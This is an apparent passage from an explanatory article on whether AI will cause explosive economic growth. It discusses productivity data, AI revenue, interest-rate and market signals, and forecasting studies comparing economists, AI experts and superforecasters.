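Korinek and colleagues cite census surveys from late 2025 in which 18% of American firms used AI. Those firms used it for few of their tasks, so the estimated share of work that AI helps with across the whole economy is much lower, at 1.4%. If that estimate is right and AI saves as much as the scenarios assume for mid-2026, it has raised productivity by only 0.25% to 0.4% in total. That effect is too small to detect in the national accounts, where the estimate of third-quarter growth was revised from 3.4% to 4.3% within a month.

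AI is already visible in spending. Brown's earlier article, *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (2026), credits AI investment and consumer spending for the strong quarter. But a data centre adds to GDP when a company builds it, whether or not it ever does useful work. The models predict an investment boom just before fast growth, but a bubble would look the same. The economists in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected this stage, in which money would first move from workers to computing and GDP would not rise until productivity improved.

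Customers pay for AI, but the revenue is small compared with the economy. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, little changed from two months earlier. That is less than 0.2% of American GDP. Christiano expected AI revenues to reach trillions of dollars before AI transformed everything, and one trillion would be twenty times OpenAI's revenue.

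Low output today is therefore a poor measure of how capable AI is. Weak links and the time firms need to reorganise add to the delay. Some benefits may never appear in GDP, such as the time a family saves by using AI to plan meals or fill in a tax form. But low output does count against predictions that capabilities like those of late 2026 would by themselves cause a boom within months.

### What investors seem to expect

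Financial market prices can help forecast a boom, because investors lose money if they ignore one that is coming. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, argues that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise before either a boom or a catastrophe. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or to die, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings.

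The same relation appears in Hanson's June 1998 essay as

$$r = p + a\,g$$

where $r$ is the rate of return, $p$ is how strongly people prefer the present (about 3%), $g$ is the growth of consumption per person, and $a$ measures aversion to risk. With $a$ equal to one, certain growth of 15% instead of 2% would raise real rates by 13 percentage points. Thirty-year American government bonds that protect against inflation paid around 2.5% in 2025. Investors as a group evidently didn't regard explosive growth as certain.

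Investors could still have thought a boom fairly likely. Someone who would be very rich in a boom puts little value on a bond payment that arrives during one, so the bond's price depends almost entirely on the payment's value if there is no boom. A 10% chance of a boom therefore lowers the price by about 10%, which raises the annual interest rate on a thirty-year bond only very slightly.

| Chance that consumption grows by 15% a year for thirty years, instead of 2% | Rise in the thirty-year real interest rate |
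|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 2.2 points |
| 90% | 7 points |
| 100% | 13 points |

Bond prices are good evidence that investors don't think a boom is nearly certain. But real rates often move by 0.3 points for reasons unrelated to AI, so bond prices are almost no help in telling whether investors give a boom a 1% or a 10% chance.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect on bond yields by measuring them around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple economic model, this means investors came to expect less growth, or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. However, there were few releases to study, and other news moved markets in the same weeks.

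The theory also treats everyone as one average saver. In the extreme scenario, the gains go to people who own capital while many office workers lose income. Workers who fear that may save more, which pushes interest rates down. But government borrowing or building data centres can push rates up even if no one expects a boom. Korinek and colleagues leave the link between growth and interest rates out of their model, but acknowledge that including it could raise the return on capital substantially.

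Share prices are even harder to interpret. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026. Lasting profits of about $90 billion a year, or 0.3% of American GDP, could justify that value to an investor who wants a 5% return. A company could earn that much in an economy growing at 3%.

AI companies' plans imply much more growth. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes estimates of how much growth would justify their investments, and regards a "moderate" scenario of five extra percentage points as the most useful benchmark. It adds that this figure depends on strong assumptions about market power and the chance of a boom. A firm may also invest heavily because it fears losing the market to a rival, even if it thinks the boom will probably be small.

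### Attempts to reconcile technologists and economists

In published forecasts, economists mostly expect AI to add less than 3 percentage points to annual growth, while people in the AI industry expect much more, up to 30. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes two attempts by the Forecasting Research Institute to find out why such groups disagree.

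For a tournament in 2022, the institute recruited 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). It asked them how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median expert said 25% and the median superforecaster said 5%. Participants then read one another's arguments, and could win rewards for explaining their reasoning well and for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the experts' median was still 25%, while the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%.

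Participants may have spent too little time on the question, which was one of dozens, so the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for a second study. Each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

The article, written by a sceptic about explosive growth, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, gives explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so a reader who doesn't already know which assumptions are right learns little from it. People's beliefs about explosive growth come mostly from a lifetime of other evidence, which a few hours of argument can't outweigh.

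Suppose the superforecasters and the experts both see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The superforecasters should raise their probability of explosive growth from 2.5% to about 5%, and the experts should raise theirs from 25% to 40%. The two groups would still disagree, even though both had updated correctly. To bring the superforecasters up to 25%, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Nothing in the economic data of 2026 is close to that strong.

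The explanation accounts for two groups moving in the same direction by different amounts, but not for why the superforecasters halved their estimate while the experts didn't change theirs. The two groups may have given the same arguments different weight, or trusted different people. The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT, so its numbers are a poor guide to what either group thinks now.

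More recent surveys find less disagreement about the near future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of economic effects, academic economists, AI company employees and three other groups each gave a median forecast of about 2.5% a year for American growth. The institute also found, according to EconoTimes, that about 80% of each group it asked expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. Published forecasts of 30% growth may therefore not be typical of views in the AI industry.

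Economists in the institute's study also predicted that if AI progress was rapid, with systems surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, annual growth up to 2050 would be only about 1.5 percentage points higher than if progress was slow. Cunningham finds this very hard to explain, because such systems would come close to his definition of AGI. Some respondents told him that AGI might lower GDP as well as raise it. But that uncertainty should have made their range of forecasts much wider for rapid progress, and even their pessimistic forecasts were higher in that case. The disagreement is therefore about how much the economy would grow once AI could do most human work, as well as when AI will be able to do it.
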